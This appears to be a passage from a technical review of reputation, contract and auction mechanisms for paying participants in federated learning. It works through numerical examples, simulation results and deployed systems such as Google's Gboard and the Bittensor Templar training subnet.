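Some events count more than others. For the weights, Kang and colleagues refer to *Towards Secure Blockchain-enabled Internet of Vehicles* (2018), an earlier paper by Kang and others in which vehicles rate roadside units. It gives good events a weight of 0.4 and bad ones 0.6, and events from the last three days a weight of 0.6 and older ones 0.4. (The 2019 text says that good events weigh more, but its simulation takes its weights from the 2018 paper.)

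Suppose a participant did well in 20 iterations last week, and in the last three days did well in 6 and badly in 4. Its link loses 10 per cent of packets, and *γ* is 0.5. The weighted counts are

good: 0.6 × 0.4 × 6 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 20 = 4.64,

bad: 0.6 × 0.6 × 4 = 1.44.

Good events make up 76 per cent of the weighted total, so belief is 0.69, distrust is 0.21 and the score is 0.74. Without the weights, the score would be 0.83.

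The server then adds the opinions of other servers. It averages them, giving more weight to servers that have dealt with the participant often, and merges the result with its own opinion so that the less certain of the two counts for less. If the others' average is a belief of 0.30, a distrust of 0.50 and an uncertainty of 0.20, the final belief is

(0.69 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.10) / (0.10 + 0.20 − 0.10 × 0.20) = 0.60.

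Uncertainty shrinks to 0.07 and the score falls to 0.63. The server hires participants whose score is above a threshold it chooses. With a threshold of 0.7, it would hire this participant based on its own experience alone, but not after taking others' opinions into account.

Uncertainty in these formulas depends on the wireless link, not on the amount of evidence, so a participant with one good iteration over a perfect link scores 1, the same as a participant with a thousand.

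### Ten simulated participants

Kang and colleagues tested the score with ten participants who trained a model to recognise handwritten digits. Four had an even mix of digits, four had only some of the digits, and two deliberately mislabelled their data. With very unbalanced data and strong attacks, the model's accuracy was 76.12 per cent, which was 7.7 per cent lower than with a single attacker.

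In another test, a participant behaved well for six tasks to build up its score, then sent bad updates to 30 servers with a probability of 0.8. At first, its score fell faster under weighted subjective logic than under the unweighted version or a rival method that only compares good events with bad ones. After about 12 iterations, it fell faster under the rival method.

Raising the threshold made the model more accurate. Above 0.35 the weighted score did as well as the rival method, and above 0.45 all three methods did equally well. However, this simulation could hardly have shown the drawback of a high threshold. The four participants with only some of the digits were honest, but excluding them did no harm because the four good ones held every digit. If the excluded participants had been the only ones with a certain digit, the model would never have learned it.

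### What goes into the record

The server can count good and bad iterations only if it can tell them apart. Kang and colleagues detect lazy participants by comparing each participant's computing time, certified by trusted hardware, with the size of its data. They detect harmful updates by testing whether each one makes the model worse, and assume the data are "sufficiently uniform" for this test to work. They leave a better test for non-identical data to future work.

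Bouchiha and Blanc (2026) show the effect of a weak check in *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*. They measured how often each of seven methods caught malicious participants and how often it flagged honest ones, in a group of 20 participants, six of them malicious. They then simulated the scores that would result if each round's verdict were a random draw at those rates. The table covers four of the methods on CIFAR-10 with non-identical data, where the attackers trained a hidden trigger into the model.

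| Method | Malicious participants caught | Honest participants flagged | Average honest score | Average malicious score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Krum (distance between updates) | 98% | 25% | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| FLAME (clusters of similar updates) | 99% | 40% | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| AutoDFL (accuracy on test data) | 53% | 28% | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| DeepSight (several kinds of cluster) | 0% | 0% | 0.97 | 0.76 |

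M-Krum flags a high share of honest participants partly because it accepts only 13 of 20 updates per round. Even if all 20 participants were honest, it would reject 35 per cent of their updates.

The simulation spreads false alarms randomly over the honest participants, so they all end up with similar scores. If M-Krum flagged the same quarter of them in every round, its false alarm rate would not change, but those participants would score as low as the attackers.

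A long track record can make up for the server being able to check only the combined update. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) has the server judge each round as a whole and lower the score of everyone who trained in a bad one. Suppose there is one attacker among 100 participants, ten participants chosen at random train in each round, and one attacker is enough to spoil a round. Every round the attacker trains in is bad, compared with 9 per cent of the rounds an honest participant trains in, so their scores soon separate. With ten attackers, the figure for honest participants rises to 63 per cent, and it takes much longer to tell them apart from attackers.

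### What a ledger protects

Kang and colleagues store the servers' opinions on a blockchain maintained by base stations and roadside units. This prevents anyone from altering an opinion later, but it does not show whether the opinion was right. Bouchiha and Blanc note the same limit in SettleFL, which pays out rewards on a blockchain but assumes that somebody has evaluated the contributions correctly.

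Servers may also lie. A server that wants to keep a good participant for itself can give it a bad rating. *Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Tariq, Serhani and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the attacks on trust scores and calls it bad-mouthing. If the others' opinions in the example above were false, an honest participant would lose the job and the false opinions would stay on the ledger. The 2018 paper argues that false opinions have little effect as long as most raters are honest. According to the survey *Blockchain-empowered Federated Learning* (2024), some systems weight each server's opinion by its credibility. In a market with only a few servers, though, two colluding servers may be the majority.

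*Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (Domingo-Ferrer, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2021) describes a protocol that makes it difficult for a server to give a participant an undeserved bad reputation. Participants pass their updates to one another before one of them submits each update, so the server judges an update without knowing whose it is. Other participants, chosen at random, keep the reputation scores.

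### What a bad record costs

The two-cost example shows how strong discipline is. A low-cost participant receives 17.78 for 16 units of work that cost it 16, so it earns a rent of 1.78 per round. Suppose income in the next round is worth 0.9 times as much as income in this one, perhaps because the project has a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round. The rents from all future rounds are then worth 1.78 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 16 today.

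If the server pays before checking, a participant that skips the work saves 16. If the server catches the participant and excludes it permanently, the participant loses future rents worth 16. Exclusion therefore deters skipping the work only if detection is certain.

If the server also withholds the pay of those it catches, a participant that skips the work has a chance of 1 − *q* of keeping both the payment and its future rents, 33.78 in all. Honest work is worth 17.78, which is this round's rent plus the future ones. Skipping doesn't pay if

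(1 − *q*) × 33.78 ≤ 17.78,

so the server has to catch at least 47 per cent of cheats. In a single round without a future, it had to catch 90 per cent.

High-cost participants earn no rent, so they lose nothing if excluded, and they can cheat on the 16-unit item as easily as anyone else. The table shows the detection rates that deter cheating under three menus.

| Menu | Low-cost, paid before the check | Low-cost, pay withheld if caught | High-cost, pay withheld if caught | Server's average profit |
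|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.78 units for 3.56, 16 units for 17.78 | 100% | 47% | 100% | 10.67 |
| 4 units for 8, 16 units for 20 | 44% | 29% | 100% | 10.00 |
| 1.78 units for 5.33, 16 units for 19.56 | 50% | 31% | 50% | 8.89 |

If high-cost participants are paid before the check, no detection rate deters them under any of these menus. The menu that is best for a server with perfect verification provides the weakest discipline of the three, because it reduces the rents that participants would lose. The third menu adds 1.78 to both payments, which costs the server that amount per participant but gives every participant a rent to lose.

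Discipline also depends on how likely participants are to return. Under the first menu, with pay withheld, the required detection rate for low-cost participants is 8 per cent if the next round is worth 0.99 of this one and 82 per cent if it is worth half. For a phone that takes part only once, it is 90 per cent. Reputation is therefore much better suited to hospitals and banks than to such phones. *Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2021) models organisations that train together indefinitely and finds that the threat of punishment in later rounds can sustain cooperation and minimise the number of free-riders if the organisations value the future enough.

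*A Reputation-Aware Defense Framework for Strategic Behaviors in Federated Learning* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes paying each participant *η* × score × alignment, where alignment measures how closely its update matches the direction of the others' and *η* sets the level of pay. The paper shows that participants stay honest if *η* is greater than the cost saved by slacking, divided by the product of the resulting drop in the score and the alignment. But the score keeps 90 per cent of its old value each round. If slacking lowers one round's evaluation by 0.5, the score drops by only 0.05, so even with perfect alignment *η* has to be more than 20 times the cost saved. At that level, an honest participant with a score of 0.9 would earn 18 times that cost. Counting the pay lost in all later rounds, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per round, reduces the required *η* to 3.8 times the cost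 saved. That still leaves participants a large rent compared with the menus above.

### Cheating now and then

A server cannot exclude everyone who fails a single check, because M-Krum flags honest participants about one round in four. If the server withheld pay each time it flagged a participant, a low-cost participant could expect 13.33 for work that costs it 16, and would leave even if it were never excluded. Scores therefore average over many rounds, which allows participants to cheat occasionally.

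With the weights from the 2018 paper and a threshold of 0.5, a participant with a perfect link stays eligible even if the server catches it cheating in 40 per cent of rounds. If the server catches only half of the cheating, the participant can cheat in 80 per cent of rounds and remain eligible. *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) punishes bad rounds more heavily, adding 0.05 to a score for good behaviour and subtracting 0.15 for suspicious behaviour. Taken alone, this rule still lets a participant cheat in one round out of four without lowering its score. A participant that cheats in 30 per cent of rounds slowly loses reputation if the server catches it every time, but gains reputation if the server misses one bad round in five.

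A long memory improves screening because it averages out errors, but it weakens discipline. With the memory that Cai and colleagues use, a participant with a score of 1 that stops working drops below 0.5 only after failing seven checks in a row. In their simulation, some participants were honest for the first 60 of 200 rounds and then did only a fifth of the training, and their scores fell sharply. But Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is more vulnerable to participants who behave well for long periods and manipulate only occasionally, which they call *reputation masking*.

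### Newcomers and new accounts

A participant with a bad record can open a new account, which researchers call *whitewashing*. How much it gains by doing so depends on the score that newcomers receive. *Social Norms for Online Communities* (2011) analyzed online communities in general and calculated that a higher starting score made members better off on average but also increased the incentive to rejoin under a new name. *Peer-to-Peer Multimedia Sharing based on Social Norms* (2011) recommends the highest starting score at which the gain from a new account is still less than the cost of opening one.

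In the two-cost example, a low-cost participant that returns under a new name can expect future rents worth 17.78. If the new name is free, the participant loses nothing by being excluded, so the server must again catch 90 per cent of cheats. A new account would have to cost 17.78, all that an honest newcomer could hope to earn, to bring the required detection rate back down to 47 per cent. One unpaid trial round has the same effect, because the newcomer gives up a payment of 17.78. A fee of half that amount leaves honest newcomers half their gain, but the server must then catch 62 per cent of cheats.

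Recent schemes for federated learning use different starting scores. In *Fast, Private, and Protected*, everybody starts with the maximum of 1, so a new account erases any bad record. Kang and colleagues, Younesi and colleagues, and Bouchiha and Blanc start everyone at 0.5, which makes a new account attractive to anyone whose score falls below that. Younesi and colleagues rule this out by assuming that participants cannot forge identities. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) also gives new accounts 0.5, although anyone can open any number of them. It relies on established participants having higher scores, and so more influence, than new accounts.

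Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues start newcomers at 0, so a participant gains nothing by taking a new name or opening extra accounts. This also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, because the server randomly discards updates from participants with low scores. Suppose it discards half of the updates from participants with a score of 0 and none from those with 0.5 or more, and that each good update it keeps adds 0.05. If newcomers' updates reach the server through others with the same score, a newcomer has to send about 14 good updates before ten of them count and its score reaches 0.5.

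*VARS-FL* (2026) scores a participant by multiplying its average quality over its last five rounds by the logarithm of one plus the number of rounds it has trained in. Newcomers again start at 0, but the server selects participants at random in the first rounds and later reserves some places for random selection. A participant with a quality of 0.9 must train in seven rounds to overtake one with a quality of 0.6 that has trained in 20, even if the latter stops training.

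The server can also base a newcomer's score on a short trial. Cai and colleagues let new participants, a fifth of the total, join their simulation halfway through. The model's accuracy dropped by 9.7 per cent when newcomers had a fixed starting score, and by 3.5 per cent when the server set each newcomer's score from its first five rounds. However, these newcomers did not try to exploit the trial. A participant with a bad record could rejoin as a newcomer and work honestly for five rounds to get a good score.

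### Honest participants with unusual data

Many scores measure how well a participant agrees with the others. In Cai and colleagues' scheme, alignment affects pay twice, once directly and once through the score. In the earlier example of ten updates, a specialist clinic has an alignment of 0.11 and the others have 0.99, so the clinic earns at most a ninth of what each of them earns. Its lower score reduces its pay further.

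*MURIM* (Madabushi, Wasif and Cho, 2025) calculates a reliability score by multiplying the results of two checks. The first compares the time a participant takes with the computing power it declares. The second looks for participants whose contribution lies far outside the middle half of the group, a sign that they added the wrong amount of privacy noise. In each check a participant gets 1 if it passes, 0.5 if the result is unclear and 0 if it fails, and the server accumulates these results over the rounds.

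The simulations had 100 participants, ten of them liars. With identically distributed data, the server removed every liar and no honest participants at any threshold from 0.10 to 0.35. With non-identical data, it had to choose between two kinds of error:

| Data | Threshold | Liars kept, of 10 | Honest participants removed, of 90 | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.05 | 1.6 | 0 | 60.4% |
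| Handwritten digits | 0.08 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 63.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.10 | 0 | 3.8 | 57.7% |
| Income records | 0.10 | 1.4 | 0 | 56.3% |
| Income records | 0.20 | 0 | 5.1 | 46.9% |
| Income records | 0.30 | 0 | 10.0 | 58.9% |

On the digits, some honest participants had scores below 0.10, close to those of the liars. The best threshold also differed for each dataset, and a server that doesn't know how many liars there are could not find the best one by counting removals.

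Madabushi and colleagues' pay formula adds separate amounts for contribution, speed and reliability, so a participant with a reliability of 0 loses only one of the three unless the server removes it. A participant can also pass the time check by training on only half of its samples at half the speed it declared, because this takes as long as the full job at the declared speed. Madabushi and colleagues say they have no formal guarantee against misreporting or collusion.

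Their scheme tries to protect unusual data by giving more weight to updates that point in rare directions when the server combines them. In the example with ten updates, the clinic's weight could rise from 10 per cent to as much as 50 per cent. But an attacker with an unusual update would gain the same influence unless the reliability check removed that update first, and a check that removes outliers may also remove the clinic's.

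Younesi and colleagues reduce the weight of participants with middling scores and exclude only those with very low ones. When they switched off this *soft exclusion*, accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points. Soft exclusion keeps some of the clinic's knowledge in the model, but if pay followed weight, the clinic would still earn less than its data are worth. The scheme also depends on its detector. On CIFAR-10, the detector's F1 score, which reflects both missed attackers and false alarms and is at best 1, was 0.79 when attackers alternated between good and bad updates and 0.29 when attackers imitated the statistics of honest updates.

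## What is gained by combining reputation with contracts or auctions?

A reputation score helps a server decide whom to hire, but it doesn't determine their pay. Contract menus and auctions determine pay, but their designers usually assume that participants deliver what they agreed to. And if good data cost as much to use as poor data, neither a choice of contract nor a low bid reveals quality. Combined schemes use reputation to judge quality and reliability, and a menu or an auction to deal with costs the server can't observe.

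### A reputation filter before a menu

Kang, Xiong and colleagues combined their reputation score with their menu of contracts in *Incentive Mechanism for Reliable Federated Learning* (2019). According to *On the Effect of Defections in Federated Learning* (2023), the server first selects candidates by their scores, and those who pass then choose from the menu. Tu and colleagues say the aim is to attract devices with both a high reputation and good data.

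Filtering by reputation can improve the mix of candidates, which a contract menu cannot do. In the earlier example of screening over ten tests, the better half of the participants would make up 85 per cent of the candidates who see the menu, instead of 50 per cent.

Filtering can also change the mix of costs, and so the prior that the server needs for its menu. In the two-cost example, suppose that half of the high-cost participants fail to qualify because their old phones often drop out, while all low-cost participants pass. Two thirds of the remaining candidates then have the low cost. The best small item shrinks from 1.78 units to 1, and the server makes an average profit of 12 per candidate. It would make 11.85 with the old menu, so it loses little by overlooking the change.

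A bigger problem is that high-cost participants earn no rent under the best menu, so the threat of exclusion gives them no reason to work. The server also still needs a prior to write the menu and a test of updates to maintain reputation scores.

### Ranking bids by reputation

A server that uses an auction instead of a contract menu no longer needs a prior about costs. In 2021, Zhang, Wu and Pan proposed RRAFL, which combines an auction with reputation. Tu and colleagues explain that some earlier auctions judged a participant's data by comparing its distribution with that of all participants' data combined, which a server in federated learning cannot see. RRAFL instead uses reputation as an indirect sign of quality.

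In their 2022 auction with payment after performance, Zhang and colleagues object that earlier auctions fix the pay before the task, so participants have no reason to work as they promised. Their own auction has four steps:

1. Each participant bids a price for the whole task. The server divides the bid by the participant's reputation and ranks the results from lowest to highest.
2. The server goes down the list and hires each participant whose bid per unit of reputation is no higher than the budget divided by the total reputation of everyone hired so far, including that participant.
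3. It sets a single rate, which is the budget divided by the winners' total reputation or the first loser's bid per unit of reputation, whichever is lower. Each winner's pay is capped at this rate times its reputation.
4. After the task, it gives each winner a performance score between 0 and 1. It multiplies the score by the rate, or by the budget divided by the winners' total score if that is higher, and pays the result up to the cap.

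The hiring rule is the *proportional share* rule that Yaron Singer published in 2010 for buyers with a fixed budget. It works as follows with a budget of 12 and four bidders.

| Participant | Bid | Reputation | Bid per unit of reputation | Budget per unit if hired | Hired | Cap on pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.9 | 3.33 | 13.33 | Yes | 4.70 |
| B | 2.7 | 0.6 | 4.50 | 8.00 | Yes | 3.13 |
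| C | 4 | 0.8 | 5.00 | 5.22 | Yes | 4.17 |
| D | 6 | 0.6 | 10.00 | 4.14 | No | – |

If all three winners match their records, they receive their caps, which add up to 12. If B instead scores 0.3 while A and C match their records, the scores add up to 2. Each unit of score is then worth 6, so B receives 1.8, less than its bid of 2.7. A and C still get their caps, and the server keeps the remaining 1.33.

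Paying after performance can deter participants who bid low because they plan to skip work. Suppose cost and score are both proportional to work, and D plans to do a quarter of the job. The work would then cost D only 1.5. If D bids that amount, it ranks first and takes C's place. With pay fixed in advance, D would receive 3 and make a profit of 1.5. Under the 2022 rule, it scores 0.15 and receives 1.09, which is less than its cost.

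### When slacking still pays

The rule compares winners with one another. If A, B and C all do half the work and their scores halve, each unit of score is worth twice as much and they all receive their full caps. The scores are also relative, because the server divides each participant's contribution in a round by the best one in that round. A group whose members all reduce their work together may therefore keep its good reputation as well as its pay.

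One winner can also gain by slacking while the others do all their work. If bids equal true costs, C makes a profit of 0.17 by doing all its work. If it does half, its work costs 2, its score is 0.4 and it receives 2.53, for a profit of 0.53. Its pay falls by less than its costs because its lower score raises the pay per unit of score.

Adding reputation discourages slacking. By Zhang and colleagues' formulas, one score of 0.4 would cut C's reputation from 0.8 to 0.60. If nothing else changed, its bid of 4 would then be too high to win the next task. C gains 0.35 once by slacking but loses 0.17 in each later task, so slacking is profitable only if C expects at most two more tasks.

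### Bad luck and truthful bids

Zhang and colleagues designed their reputation measure to fall easily and rise slowly. If B has a reputation of 0.6, scoring 0.3 in a task lowers it to 0.42, while scoring 0.9 raises it only to 0.69.

They call a winner dishonest whenever its score is below its past reputation. But an honest participant's score also varies, for instance because the other winners are better this time. Suppose that C always does its best and its score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.7 and 0.9, while A and B match their records. C makes a loss a quarter of the time, when it scores below 0.75. Because the cap prevents high scores from making up for low ones, its average profit is 0.09 instead of 0.17.

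Two scores of 0.7 in a row would lower C's reputation to 0.74, and C would lose its place in the auction. The server updates only the winners' reputations, so C could not regain its place unless it bid below its cost or its rivals changed.

Luck also undermines the proof that truthful bidding is best. The proof assumes that a participant's score doesn't depend on its bid. It also assumes that, when an honest bid would win and an inflated one would lose, the score is at least as high as the participant's reputation. Suppose C's cost were 4.15. An honest bid would still win, because the cap is 4.17, but C would be paid 4.09 on average, less than its cost. It would do better to bid too high and lose. The guarantee that nobody is worse off for taking part has the same limit, since Zhang and colleagues prove it only for participants who match or exceed their records.

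### What the performance score measures

The performance score multiplies a participant's contribution by its trustworthiness. To measure contributions, the server runs each participant's model on its own validation set and gives more weight to examples that most models get wrong. Suppose three models each assign a probability of 90 per cent to the right answer on an easy image. On a hard image, the first model assigns 90 per cent and the other two assign 10 per cent. The hard image gets 94 per cent of the weight, so the first participant's contribution is 0.90 and the others' contributions are 0.15 each, compared with 0.50 each under equal weights. This weighting could reward a specialist clinic for its knowledge of a rare disease, provided the server's validation set includes cases of that disease.

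Trustworthiness depends on a leave-one-out test, which an update fails if including it raises the model's *loss* (its error measure) by more than 0.005. A participant that fails two rounds out of ten has a trustworthiness of 0.92, and one that fails five has 0.05. The clinic's updates could fail often if they make the model worse on common cases, and its low trustworthiness would then cancel the credit for its rare cases.

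A participant that returns the server's model unchanged might do better than the clinic. With ten winners of roughly equal weight, its copy reduces the round's progress by about a tenth, so it passes the test once a round lowers the loss by less than 0.05. Late in training, its contribution is also close to an honest participant's.

The validation data are another demanding requirement. In the experiments, the server had 5,000 examples for validation and another 5,000 for testing, while each participant had 1,000 for training.

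### What the experiments compare

Zhang and colleagues simulated 30 participants with equal amounts of data. Half had correct labels, and the rest were in three groups of five with 70, 40 and 10 per cent correct labels. Bids rose with quality, from between 1 and 3 for the worst data to between 4 and 6 for the best. A menu of contracts cannot sort participants in this situation. The results come from the last 45 of 50 tasks, after participants had built up records.

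| How the server hired | Winners with correct labels, digits | Loss, digits | Winners with correct labels, clothing | Loss, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 auction | 100% | 0.375 | 100% | 0.892 |
| RRAFL (2021) | 100% | 0.375 | 100% | 0.894 |
| Highest reputation first | 95% | 0.377 | 96% | 0.894 |
| At random | 49% | 0.441 | 49% | 1.008 |
| Lowest bid first | 28% | 0.498 | 31% | 1.159 |

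Hiring by bid alone is worse than hiring at random here, because the lowest bidders have the worst data. Reputation corrects this and accounts for nearly all of the improvement in the model. The 2022 auction barely improves on RRAFL, but this comparison is little evidence about payment after performance, because the simulated participants don't reduce their effort when their pay is fixed.

In a separate simulation with 100 participants, Zhang and colleagues measured how much reputation the server got per unit of money spent. Their auction did better than several alternatives but worse than hiring by reputation alone, which does not ensure truthful bids. They drew each score from within 0.1 of the participant's reputation, so about half of the winners counted as dishonest by chance.

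### Participants who arrive one at a time

The server normally collects all the bids before running an auction. Zhang and colleagues' online version lets participants join during training. If the server rejected the first arrivals and only used their bids to learn a fair rate, everyone would want to arrive late, so it holds an ordinary proportional share auction before the first round, with 35 per cent of the budget in the experiments. It also splits all participants into two groups by identity number and, from the second round on, uses each group's bids to set the other group's rate. Participants therefore can't influence their own rate through their bids.

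Suppose training takes ten rounds, and a participant with a reputation of 0.8 and a cost of 3 per round arrives before the fourth round. It bids 3, which is 3.75 per unit of reputation. If the other group's rate is 5, the server hires it for the remaining seven rounds and pays 7 × 0.8 × 5 = 28 for work that costs 21. If the rate rises later, the server also raises the pay of participants it has already hired, as far as the budget allows, so they lose nothing by joining early.

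Zhang and colleagues prove that participants do best by reporting their true cost and arrival time only while enough of the budget remains. The online version also drops payment after performance and instead bases pay on reputation at the time of hiring, so poor work affects pay only for later tasks.

In the experiments, the scheme's loss on handwritten digits was 0.439, the same as for RRAFL, which receives all bids in advance. On pictures of clothing it was 1.116, compared with 1.138 for RRAFL and 1.457 for random hiring. Apart from wrong labels, the participants' data were identically distributed, so the results don't show how well the scheme would handle unusual data.

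### Later combined designs

*CARE* (Liu, Chan and colleagues, 2025) extends the rule of ranking by bid per unit of reputation to several servers with limited budgets and to participants who shouldn't work together, for example because they share a wireless channel or have data from the same source. Each server can hire only a limited number from each such group. If A and B in the example belonged to one group and the server could take only one of them, it would hire A and C and spend its whole budget of 12 on them. A's pay would rise from 4.70 to 6.35.

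Such limits can protect variety in the data, which reputation scores often undervalue. But the server has to know which participants share a data source, which earlier schemes treated as hidden. Liu and colleagues also take reputations as given, and participants receive the same pay however well they perform.

If the servers pool their budgets, the total reputation they hire is provably at least 1/(2 + r) of the best possible total, where r is the ratio of the highest reputation to the lowest. If reputations range from 0.1 to 1, this guarantees only a twelfth of the best total. In experiments on image datasets, total reputation was on average about 824 per cent higher than with other methods, and the model's accuracy about 57 per cent higher.

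Other schemes keep the order of Kang and colleagues' joint design but replace the menu with an auction. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Truthful and Reliable Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning*, first screen out participants who behave badly or do too little. They then run a reverse auction in which a program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) picks the set of winners with the largest joint gain. They state that the auction is incentive compatible. When each bidder offers a single job at a single price, this requires that a winning bidder would still win with a lower bid, which is harder to guarantee for a learned rule than for a ranking.

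*Reliable federated learning based on dual-reputation reverse auction mechanism* (2024) combines two kinds of reputation with a reverse auction because a server can't observe local training, which leaves it open to attack. This works only to the extent that the results used to judge reputation reveal what happened on the device.

*Blockchain based secure and truthful entity participation scheme* combines a contract menu with audits by a committee chosen by reputation. If the budget is too small for the ideal menu, the server offers the same item to several neighbouring types. In simulations, participants did best by revealing their true type and making an effort. The scheme shifts checking from the server to the committee, which needs its own evidence that a participant trained. The blockchain stores only essential metadata, so it can't supply all of that evidence.

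Madabushi and colleagues use neither bids nor menus. Their server sets pay by a formula, so it needs no prior, but it also doesn't learn participants' costs. They calculate a participant's benefit as its pay minus the computing resources it reports, with the resources divided by a scaling factor so that neither term dominates. Whether a participant's calculated benefit is positive therefore depends partly on that factor. In their simulation on income records, reliable participants earned more than unreliable ones under every payment rule they tested, and the gap was largest under the server's formula.

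## What do running systems show about these assumptions?

Nearly all the participants described so far existed only in simulations, where they behaved according to the designers' formulas. Real paid participants are harder to find. Google and Apple train models on their customers' phones without paying anyone, hospitals and banks train models with partners they have chosen, and a few open networks pay strangers in cryptocurrency.

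### Phones whose owners earn nothing

Google keeps the burden of taking part small instead of paying people for it. It trains only on phones that are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The models described in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) learn from what people click and type anyway, so the data cost their owners nothing, unlike the samples in Karimireddy and colleagues' model of free-riding.

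Google still misjudged who was taking part when it trained search suggestions for its Gboard keyboard. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018) reports that Google selected phones set to US or Canadian English, but many phones in India and other countries have US English as their default, so they joined the training too. The server had used the language setting as a sign of a hidden type, the kind of English the owner writes. Google corrected this in later versions. Nobody had tried to mislead the server, but if Google had paid extra for North American users, some owners would have had a reason to change the setting.

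Gboard is a counterexample to Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya's claim that participation drops significantly without incentives. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 8.5 million unique devices in Google's previous system and 17.8 million uploads in the new one. *A Survey on Federated Learning Systems* (2019) suggests that keyboard users may join to get better word predictions. But Gboard users take part unless they opt out, so their participation doesn't show that they weighed the benefits against the drawbacks. Apple has also used customers' devices to train a model for selecting apps (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application*, 2025).

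Google's new system changes what the server has to take on trust, because phones no longer train the model. They encrypt their training data and upload it, and Google's servers train the model inside trusted hardware. A key service, which also runs in trusted hardware, releases the decryption keys only to programs that Google has listed in a public log. Here the server's chips have to provide attestation to the phone, whereas in the earlier discussion the participant's chip had to provide it to the server.

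Phones in Google's new system upload data instead of training on it, so skipping training is no longer a possible hidden action. The server also no longer depends on when phones are available. The old system let a phone contribute only once in a set period, such as 144 hours, and Google had to tune that period around the daily cycle of phone use. The new one gathers all the uploads first and then uses each phone's data equally often. Google still can't tell whether the uploaded data are genuine, because the hardware verifies Google's program but not what the phone sent.

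In return, the data leave the phone, which federated learning originally ruled out. In 2024, Google redefined the term to require that participants control which programs may use their data, wherever the data are. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted hardware has known weaknesses.

### Choosing partners instead of paying strangers

Departments within a company may train a model together because regulations keep them from pooling their records. *A Survey on Federated Learning Systems* gives the example of a department with transaction records that helps another predict customers' credit. Separate organisations join to get a better model, such as one that reads chest X-rays. *Federated Learning Architecture* (2026) describes a joint project by Google Cloud and SWIFT, the interbank messaging network, to prevent fraud in cross-border payments.

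When the participants' reward is the model itself, the server's operator doesn't need to know their costs to set a price, but still needs to know who contributed. Named partners can settle that in an agreement that fixes how much data each one supplies, divides the running costs and permits audits. A partner that breaches the agreement can't easily return under a new name. But the partners can enforce only what someone can check, and an auditor can count a hospital's records more easily than judge how much they improve the model. A partner could therefore still free-ride by supplying low-quality data.

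Some operators of large training runs over the internet have also avoided strangers. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compares its own run, which was open to anyone, with two that admitted only approved participants. One of these, INTELLECT-1, trained a language model with 10 billion parameters on at most 14 machines. Requiring approval spared its operators the problem of false identities but limited who could contribute.

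### Scoring strangers

Lidin and colleagues ran their training on Bittensor, a network that pays for AI work in its own cryptocurrency, TAO. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counts 128 *subnets*, each a market for one task with up to 256 members. The participants who do the work and the *validators* who score it each receive, as a group, 41 per cent of the tokens that a subnet distributes, and the subnet's owner receives the other 18 per cent.

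These networks only partly test the designs for federated learning. They test how participants with hidden costs, hidden effort and possibly several accounts respond to money. But participants train on public web text, so nobody has private data of unknown quality, and their updates are public, so secure aggregation doesn't hide individual contributions.

The scoring system for one training subnet, Templar, is called Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. In each round a validator tests a few participants:

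1. It measures the shared model's error on a small batch of text, applies the participant's update and measures again. The fall in error is the participant's result for that round.
2. These results jump around from one round to the next, so the validator only ranks the participants it tested and turns the rankings into a long-run rating, as in competitive games.
3. It checks whether the update helps more on text assigned to that participant than on other text. Real training on the assigned text should have this effect, while an update copied from someone else should not.
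4. It multiplies the rating by a running average of the results of step 3. A participant that always copies ends up with a score near zero.

Each account's pay is proportional to the square of the difference between its score and the lowest score. Squaring discourages participants from splitting their hardware between accounts. Suppose one participant's hardware earns a score of 2, the lowest score is zero, and everyone else's squared scores add up to 12. With one account, the participant receives 4/16 of the pay, or 25%. With the hardware split between two accounts that each score 1, the participant receives 2/14, or about 14%.

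| What the participant does | Its squared scores | Share of pay |
|---|---|---|
| Runs one account with all its hardware | 4 | 25% |
| Runs two accounts with half the hardware each | 2 | 14% |
| Sends the same update from two accounts, undetected | 8 | 40% |

The squared payment only works together with the check on assigned text. Without that check, duplicate accounts would be very profitable.

### Did the pay produce work?

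In the first live run, participants trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. They received a standard training script but could change it. For the first half of the run, the model improved faster than one that Lidin and colleagues trained conventionally with the same number of machines. Lidin and colleagues infer that the rewards led participants to process more text than the script required, or to tune the script better.

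Unlike the simulation results, this evidence comes from real people who chose how hard to work. It is still indirect, because nobody could measure how much text each participant used and there was no unpaid run for comparison. The two models ended about level, and both scored 51.0 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning.

The 2026 run was much larger, producing a model with 72 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of text). At least 70 participants contributed, and the operators expected each to have eight or more high-end Nvidia B200 processors. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6 per cent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained in a data centre on almost twice as much text. It scored lower on HellaSwag, at 80.6 per cent against 84.3.

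On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the server used 16.9 of them. The server accepted at most 20 and deliberately kept spare participants to replace any that dropped out, so not all of the unused updates came from cheats. Fewer participants joined than the operators had planned for, which meant that getting through the text would take longer, and they had to stretch the training schedule partway through. Operators who pay strangers to take part therefore need to forecast turnout as well as costs.

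### What participants tried

Participants in the Templar subnet also found ways to earn money without working. According to Bittensor's *τemplar*, an undated page on the subnet, some copied others' published updates. Some did good work until they had a high score, then switched off their machines and kept earning from that score. This weakness was predicted for reputation schemes that give lasting weight to past work.

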